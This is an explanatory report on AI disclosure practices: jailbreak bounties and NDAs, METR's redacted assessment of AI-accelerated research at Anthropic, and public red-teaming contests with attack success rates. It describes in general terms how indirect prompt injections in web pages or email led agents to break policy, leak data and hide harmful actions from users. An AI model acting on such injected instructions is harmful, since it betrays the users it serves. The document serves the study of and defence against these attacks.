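This case falls between a flaw and a capability. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can patch them, but organisations can replace the affected algorithms. If Anthropic and OpenAI need months to do this with all their resources, a small hospital or a local government will need longer. The method could therefore remain dangerous for years after the announcement, which is a good reason to withhold it.

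Withholding the names is also reasonable, since a name would show attackers and rival laboratories where to look, and defenders can follow the advice without it. Complete silence would have been a poor choice because others could find such weaknesses too. Two companies had already done so separately, though they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same, and they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

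The companies were least clear about how serious the weaknesses are. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three government bodies had also found no immediate and widespread threat three days earlier, but that one of them, the National Security Agency, had separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments can be true if the danger is large but still some time away, though readers had no way to tell whether that was the case.

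*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin investors, for example, could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that proves who owns a coin. Bitcoin's price rose briefly on the day of the joint statement and had fallen back by mid-afternoon. Publishing a rough estimate of the computing power an attack would need might have helped people judge how quickly to act, without being much use to attackers.

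### Is jailbreak disclosure broken?

Coordinated disclosure should suit jailbreaks well, because developers can usually fix them. But Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, argue that it barely exists for jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in better terms for people who do so.

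Reportedly, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA to join. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all findings and communications. The secrecy can continue indefinitely, whereas ordinary coordinated disclosure lets researchers publish once the flaw is fixed.

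Developers can fairly argue for keeping the exact prompts secret for longer, because fixes are often partial and a published method might help someone find a variation that still works. But this doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed.

The NDAs cause a further problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the terms don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported it to one company to warn the others. The first company may then fix its model while the rest remain exposed without knowing it. PHP's developers also had to protect many organisations at once, so they gave them the fix privately and agreed on a date with them. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share such information, but outsiders don't know how much they use the arrangement.

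Any programmes that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have for reporting security flaws exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He blacked out the dangerous parts of his evidence and received only an automated reply.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong solution because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers people to use the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples, and that researchers can't describe a method through the buttons. The second point seems decisive, because the company needs to know what it is trying to fix even if the fix takes years.

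They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, because a written report could later help show that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. Researchers also have legal worries, since looking for jailbreaks usually violates a company's terms of use.

Anthropic has given a more practical answer, at least for hacking. After an alleged jailbreak led the American government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, the company opened a programme that anyone can use without signing an NDA. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are. The scale partly addresses another of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that companies grade reports by their own unpublished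 standards and have a reason to grade them low.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic treats hacking more openly than biology because it faced more outside pressure over hacking, not because the risks differ. That may be right, but the risks do differ. A company can often repair software after someone reveals how to attack it, whereas nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. This justifies stricter secrecy about what a model wrote, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

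One proposal is to limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, and to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. It also includes a longer-term plan for an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would grade reports, warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish figures on how long fixes take.

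The PHP leak shows the main risk of this plan, which is that every extra recipient could leak the finding. One of the leaks came from a company trusted with the fix. But PHP's embargo held for nearly ten weeks, even though it involved far more organisations than there are frontier developers. A clearinghouse could also reduce the risk by sending the full method only to companies whose models it had confirmed were vulnerable.

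A group of university researchers introduced FLARE-AI in July 2026, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies don't have to respond to the reports.

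## How far can readers trust a redacted report?

The best-documented case of a company redacting findings before publication is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which came out on 5 November 2026 without most of its key evidence.

For the assessment, METR's staff read records and interviewed people. They neither asked for nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The assessment wasn't red teaming, because nobody tried to make a model fail or show a dangerous ability. It is still relevant to red teaming, since testers who work inside companies accept similar limits on what they publish.

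### What METR did at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

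METR was unpaid, as in its other assessments, but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR set out to determine whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. This matters because progress could keep accelerating if AI systems help build better successors.

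### The estimate

METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those that a program or a language model can grade), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and METR said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence on Anthropic's rate of progress is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

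The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, a year's work would produce only about five extra weeks of progress, which few people would call a dramatic acceleration.

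METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also seems to have had a fairly slow period before late 2025. Its models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so the scores are becoming less informative.

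Even so, METR's access improved the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. The report also plots unreleased models, which make that explanation much less convincing. Anthropic let METR publish this part of the evidence, so readers can examine it themselves.

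METR is less sure how much of the acceleration is due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

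In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, on average, at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. That seems right, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result, and the experiment may fail.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it used that right to remove what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The items it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

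*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration mainly to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version, so she read it much as an outsider would.

The redactions affect METR's conclusions unequally:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic withheld |
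|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | The benchmark trend, including unreleased models, and the results of other methods | Other measures of progress, including estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI now causes most of the acceleration | Some staff opinions and informal polls | METR's main reasons |
| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Little beyond the conclusion | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

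Readers can therefore be fairly confident that something has sped up, less confident that AI is the main cause, and much less confident about what will happen next. But governments most need to know what will happen next, because they would have more time to prepare if a shortage of computing power or data were about to slow Anthropic down.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions as the report, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

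This is the usual argument for keeping training methods secret. It is reasonable for much of the material but less convincing for summary figures. A competitor could learn from a rounded estimate of how much faster Anthropic's training methods are improving that large gains are possible, but it can already learn that from the headline figure of two. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

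### Two versions of the August 2026 Risk Report

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which was not available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the public version. In that version, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release.

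Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic also said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Brinsa gives the public wording as "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that the acceleration was 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

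The difference matters because the number has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the change. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

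METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

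Anthropic's public sentence may still have been accurate. "Twice as fast" can mean twice as fast as before, or twice as fast as the company would be now without AI. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at 2 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast. On this simple reading, METR's own October estimates would be consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2".

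However, the public sentence would have led readers to think Anthropic was confident of being below two, and the private version shows that it wasn't. Readers can see a marked redaction, but they can't tell that a confident sentence has replaced a doubtful one unless they have read both versions. METR could point out the difference because Anthropic had given it both and had no power to suppress its opinion. Exposing that difference may be the most useful result of the arrangement.

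Anthropic also asked one of its own Claude models to review part of the report. The review began by declaring a conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the review, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and could have published an abstract version instead. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. A model reviewing its own maker is a poor substitute for an outsider, but the suggestion is good because a short summary without the sensitive details would give readers more information than a blank space.

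### What a marked redaction tells a reader

When METR marks a redaction, readers learn that some evidence exists, roughly what it concerns, and whether a conclusion depends on it. They can then lower their confidence in that conclusion without dismissing the whole report.

Readers don't learn how strong the hidden evidence is. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make and has a stronger case in private. He also says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If so, something they saw probably changed their minds, which is some reason to take the hidden evidence seriously. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other scientists who read the same documents might have settled on 1.4.

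Readers also cannot tell from the redactions alone which way the missing evidence points, because a company may hide more than bad news. Anthropic did not stop METR from saying that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration, even though this reflected poorly on the company. It is also unclear which news would have been bad. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors while alarming regulators.

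METR says it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, but it says it has described, at least in outline, every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

Cotra's calculation gives an idea of how much the missing figures matter. She estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Better models come from more training compute and better methods. Since compute isn't growing faster than before, methods must be improving at more than twice the old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra gets about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to around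 10 because the easiest improvements get used up first.

Her reasoning is clear, but small changes in the starting figure greatly change the result. If the overall rate has risen by only 1.3 times, the same steps (before her last adjustments) give a labour speed-up of about 2 to 2.5 times. If it has tripled, they give 16 to 25 times. METR said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it, and readers of the public report cannot rule out either a twofold or a 25-fold speed-up. The withheld estimates of algorithmic progress would probably narrow the range a good deal, since they bear directly on the middle step.

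The 12-fold speed-up in the Slack polls is close to Cotra's estimate of 10-fold, as she notes. This supports her estimate only slightly, because both figures are rough.

### Formal rights and actual redactions

Of two recent METR reports, the one written under stricter terms lost less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later METR published its assessment of research speed, which was not subject to a veto but was missing most of its best evidence.

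The likely explanation is that the October reviewers had much less to reveal. They read only Anthropic's internal Risk Report and described their review as fairly lightweight. When evaluators see more confidential material, the company has more to remove from their report. The share of evidence that a company redacts is therefore a poor measure of its openness, because a company that showed evaluators nothing sensitive would have nothing to redact.

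How far readers can trust a redacted report depends largely on whether its conclusions rest on the missing material. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato listed these cuts publicly when someone asked, and said that none had affected the conclusions. Readers can reasonably disregard redactions like these. The November 2026 redactions, however, removed evidence that METR's conclusions rested on.

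Readers should also check who could edit the text and who approved it. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this chance to edit in a note on independence. Without that note, a reader could easily have assumed that the wording was entirely METR's. The findings also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview.

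### Is METR independent enough?

Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR, so it matters whether METR deserves that trust. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, comparing them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered flatly that METR is not.

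Gyges' main objection concerns METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside, and that a bank supervisor can send people to prison, whereas METR's staff would be working among friends.

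METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks. That is about six months of work for one person, which is enough to study one question but not to supervise a company.

The third difficulty is money. Gyges argues that an evaluator that accepts free tokens worth millions of dollars isn't independent, even if it refuses cash. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme got the money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. The connection is real,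 but METR could survive without the money. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR reported in August, it makes up about a seventh.

Finally, Gyges points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Something similar happened on a small scale during the assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could tell the public, but unlike a bank supervisor, it could not insist that the check continue.

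METR has partial answers to the other objections. It took no money for the assessment, declared the redactions, and had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its rules are, because it has published criticism that an evaluator trying mainly to please Anthropic would not have. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's February argument for relying on a weak survey of its staff and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported that this was probably happening. It also told readers, shortly before a planned sale of shares, that Anthropic's public report had understated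 the acceleration.

But friendship and dependence rarely make people write things they know to be false. They are more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to fight over a redaction or press a question that annoys the host. METR attributed some of its judgement calls in the Frontier Risk Report partly to its need for good working relationships, and noted in November that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Readers can't see which objections METR decided not to raise, so its good record on published conclusions is only limited reassurance.

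Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without anyone's permission, and the review would help readers more than further assurances from METR. But it wouldn't give METR more staff or any power over Anthropic, or show whether METR had interpreted the hidden evidence well.

Someone else has to see the evidence to check a redacted report's conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want the full report and should subpoena Anthropic for it. A government institute could also review it in confidence, if Anthropic agreed. Neither would have to publish any trade secrets. A second group of scientists, whom Anthropic had not chosen, could just tell the public whether they too would have said "about twice as fast".

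## What has red teaming open to the public found?

METR saw a great deal inside Anthropic but could publish little of its best evidence. Members of the public usually see only what an ordinary customer sees, but the organisers of a public exercise can often publish how each model did.

### The first public events

The first big public test took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. About 2,200 people took 50-minute turns trying to make chatbots from eight companies reveal hidden information, state falsehoods or produce stereotypes. At the 2024 event, about 500 people tested a single open model, OLMo, and could earn money by showing that its developer's published description of it needed correcting.

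In autumn 2024 the American standards agency NIST ran a test open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in everyday roles, trying to get harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software in person at CAMLIS, a security conference. The team also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teamers.

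Kennedy and colleagues argue that members of companies' own red teams are often too similar in background and rely too much on the company's idea of harm, and that a crowd drawn from a whole country should notice other problems. This is plausible, but their short paper describes the design of the exercises and gives almost no results, so readers can't tell whether the crowd found anything the companies had missed.

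### Contests with prizes

In September 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened the Arena, a website where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that participants in the first contest broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but someone usually succeeded within about a day.

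Gray Swan then moved from chatbots to agents. In March and April 2025 it ran a month-long contest with Britain's AI Security Institute, using 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow. Participants succeeded if they got an agent to violate its policy, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to government experts. Anyone can join the Arena, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

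*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of misbehaviour tested. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks typed to the agent directly. This is a risk for anyone who lets an agent read their email, because strangers can send emails that contain hidden attacks.

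A second contest, in late 2025, used only hidden attacks. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

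Even the lowest success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A longer contest would probably have produced more. The crowd attacked Opus about 12,000 times. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester who made only 100 attempts would have had about a 60% chance of finding no successful attack.

These rates don't show how often real attacks would work. Participants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could see the conversation leading up to it, which a real attacker usually couldn't. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and one model that Dziemian and colleagues tested both ways was somewhat easier to beat with reasoning off.

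Gray Swan repeated the contest five times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, one of its sponsors. In October, Gray Swan began a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes. By December, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. In a November 2026 contest, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

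These figures don't establish a trend, because the contests used different scenarios and models, and the spring 2025 percentages count sessions while the later ones count attempts. Rerunning old attacks on a newer model gives better evidence. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the gap arises because the set included attacks developed against the older model, but the gap is large enough to suggest real improvement.

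### Who receives the attacks

Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks that had beaten an open model from Alibaba but no closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the British and American government institutes everything. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the American institute will use the data to improve its own security tests.

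The caution is justified because an attack that works on a strong model tends to work on weaker ones too. The attacks in the set that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Publishing them would give people a method that works on most of the industry's models.

The same finding shows a weakness in how the organisers share the data. If Google receives only the attacks aimed at its own models, it may not see attacks on Opus that would also work on Gemini. Gray Swan could solve this by also giving each company the results of the reruns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had a similar complaint about bounties, whose secrecy rules can stop a researcher from warning a second company.

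### Other languages

Singapore has done the most to test models in languages other than English. In November 2024 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, brought together experts from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four models: Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION (GovInsider, *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*). They found more than 1,000 prompts that elicited stereotypes, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, and more than 300 people joined an online round in December. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced useful data for building new tests, and that the Singapore government is now working on them.

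A second exercise, in January 2026, tested whether AI applications would leak secrets. Institutes in 14 countries nominated the roughly 80 red teamers, so it wasn't strictly public. Each person attacked seven simulated applications in both English and a regional language such as Khmer, Thai or Hindi.

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four types. Three worked more often in the regional languages than in English, with the success rate for one rising from 22% to 53%. The fourth worked less often, at 26% compared with 38% in English. Vietnamese testers who had quickly solved the easy tasks tried the same approach on applications in other regional languages and did much worse. A company therefore can't assume that fixing a problem in English, or even in one regional language, fixes it in every language.

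The exact figures deserve less weight because the applications ran on two fairly small open models, and people who had solved a task in one language may have found it easier in the other. IMDA also found that the same prompt could extract the secret on one try and fail on the next.

### Company bounties

Unlike a contest, which lasts a few weeks, a bounty can stay open for as long as the product is on sale. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, compares what three companies offer. The table lists the terms as the post describes them.

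| Programme | What earns a reward | Reward | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, safety** | Mostly agents that cause real harm | From $250 | The problem must recur at least half the time; disallowed answers don't count |
| **OpenAI, biology** | One jailbreak that works on all five test questions | $25,000 | Accepted applicants only, NDA, one product, about three months |
| **Anthropic, biology** | New jailbreaks that work on a wide range of harmful questions | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants or invited experts only, NDA |
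| **Google, AI products** | Mainly agents that take harmful actions or leak data | Up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks don't count |

OpenAI had paid for only six reports since its safety programme began in July 2025, and the average recent payment was the $250 minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may be fairly robust, that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

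The contests make the reassuring explanation a little less convincing because participants repeatedly beat OpenAI's models, although they had more information than a real attacker would. The rule that a problem must recur at least half the time probably also matters. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models, but that wouldn't deter a criminal who can try again for free.

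OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a security sprint with outside researchers. The new top reward is about the same as the whole prize fund for the spring 2025 contest, in which Gray Swan paid 161 people.

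### What crowds do well and what they rarely test

A crowd can make thousands of attempts to trigger a failure that happens once in 200 tries, and its members bring languages and habits that a small team lacks. Kahn reports that the best participant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A company recruiting security specialists might never have found that person.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do this work has shrunk as the tests have become more technical. The Arena still has a community of about 15,000, but he said it would be shrinking without a lot of effort to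 keep people interested. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly for this reason.

The public has occasionally tested unreleased models, including several in the spring 2025 contest whose names were hidden. Fredrikson said that every model in the public Arena has its safeguards on, while Gray Swan's private arenas sometimes use models without safeguards and admit only vetted people who have signed NDAs. Public red teaming therefore mostly tests safeguards rather than the models' underlying abilities.

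Crowds have also done little to measure dangerous capabilities in specialist fields. The biology bounties test whether a jailbreak gets answers to set questions, which is weak evidence of whether those answers would help someone build a weapon. Only an expert can judge that, and nobody should publish the answers. Hacking is easier to open to the public because a practice network can show whether an attack worked. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held in November and December 2025, participants competed for $100,000 by using coding agents to break into computer networks. But a win reflects the person's skill as well as the model's, and separating the two would require people of similar skill to attempt the same tasks without the model.

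### Critics and organisers

Public events give the companies that take part good publicity, but critics doubt that they achieve much else. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three events. They object that companies invite the public to test systems that are already built, when it is too late for the public to influence whether or how to build them. They also think that typing prompts into a model is too narrow a test, because red teams in other fields examine the organisation as well as its technology. One security specialist told them that the point of the job was to tell an organisation it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models.

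Singh and colleagues still see value in the events as public education. CAISI defends contests on more technical grounds, arguing that fixed tests go out of date as attackers adapt, so it helps to watch real people adapt to a real defence. The results support CAISI on this, because every sponsor's model was reported to have failed, which would be unlikely if the contest were purely for publicity.

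Sponsors influence what the public tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the late 2025 contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the paper on it. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and a program checked for the harmful action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. This gave the ranking of the models some protection against favouritism, but it couldn't stop sponsors from leaving out an awkward subject. At CAMLIS, the owners of the models applied to have them tested, so a company with something to hide could stay away.

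*Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, a forum post, proposes that companies name specific things their models will never do, including some harmless ones, and let anyone try to prove them wrong. An independent body would publish the results after removing anything dangerous. People could also keep their methods secret, so that a company couldn't just patch each example and declare the problem solved.

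A commenter replied that this would direct effort towards pretend dangers. The post's author expected that a company that could reliably prevent one kind of output would be better at preventing others. That may be true of a model's general training, but companies also build special filters for subjects such as biological weapons. A film guide that gives away an ending is therefore little evidence about how well those filters work.

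Secrecy rules are a stronger complaint against bounties than against contests. The biology bounties require NDAs, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has fixed. Gray Swan told participants in its arena at DEF CON in 2025 to keep successful attacks secret until at least 30 days after it closed. A fixed period like this gives companies time to respond without silencing anyone for good, though 30 days may be too short for attacks that work on many models. (Whether a participant who publishes has legal protection is a separate matter.)

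The complaint that nobody acts on the findings is the hardest to answer. Organisers can show that they sent the data to the companies, and newer models seem harder to beat. But companies rarely say which fix came from which contest, and they might have made the same improvements anyway. Gray Swan could test this by choosing some successful attacks at random, withholding them from the companies for a few months, and then running all the attacks on the next models. If the shared attacks failed much more often than the withheld ones, the contest would have made a difference. It would have to exclude the most dangerous attacks from the test, since withholding those could put users at risk.

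### Comparing public and confidential testing

None of these exercises compared public and confidential testing of the same model. The spring 2025 contest included models that companies had not yet released and that confidential testers may also have examined, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports only what the crowd found. Gray Swan is well placed to try such a comparison because it runs both public and private arenas.

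A fair comparison of public and confidential red teaming would give both groups the same version of the model, the same targets and the same definition of success. Neither group should see the other's findings, and the judges shouldn't know which group an attack came from. The organisers would also have to record hours and pay, because 2,000 people working for a month should find more than five people working for a week. Holding conditions constant is feasible, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same test on four models' safeguards. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but could not break those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

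Confidential testers usually differ from the public in both expertise and access, so comparing the two groups doesn't show which difference matters. Adding a third group of specialists who get only the public version would show this. If these specialists found no more than the public did, while specialists with deeper access found much more, companies should worry less about recruiting experts and more about what they let testers see.

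The overlap between the groups' findings would also help estimate how many weaknesses both groups missed. Suppose the crowd finds 60 distinct weaknesses and the specialists find 20, of which 12 are the same. The crowd has then found 60% of the specialists' weaknesses. If it has also found 60% of all weaknesses, there are about 100 in total. Together the groups have found 68, so about 32 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones.

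## What protects testers who want to speak?

Nathan Labenz was one of about 30 outsiders who red teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022. He told the full story a year later, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* It is one participant's account and gives OpenAI's reasons only as Labenz heard them.

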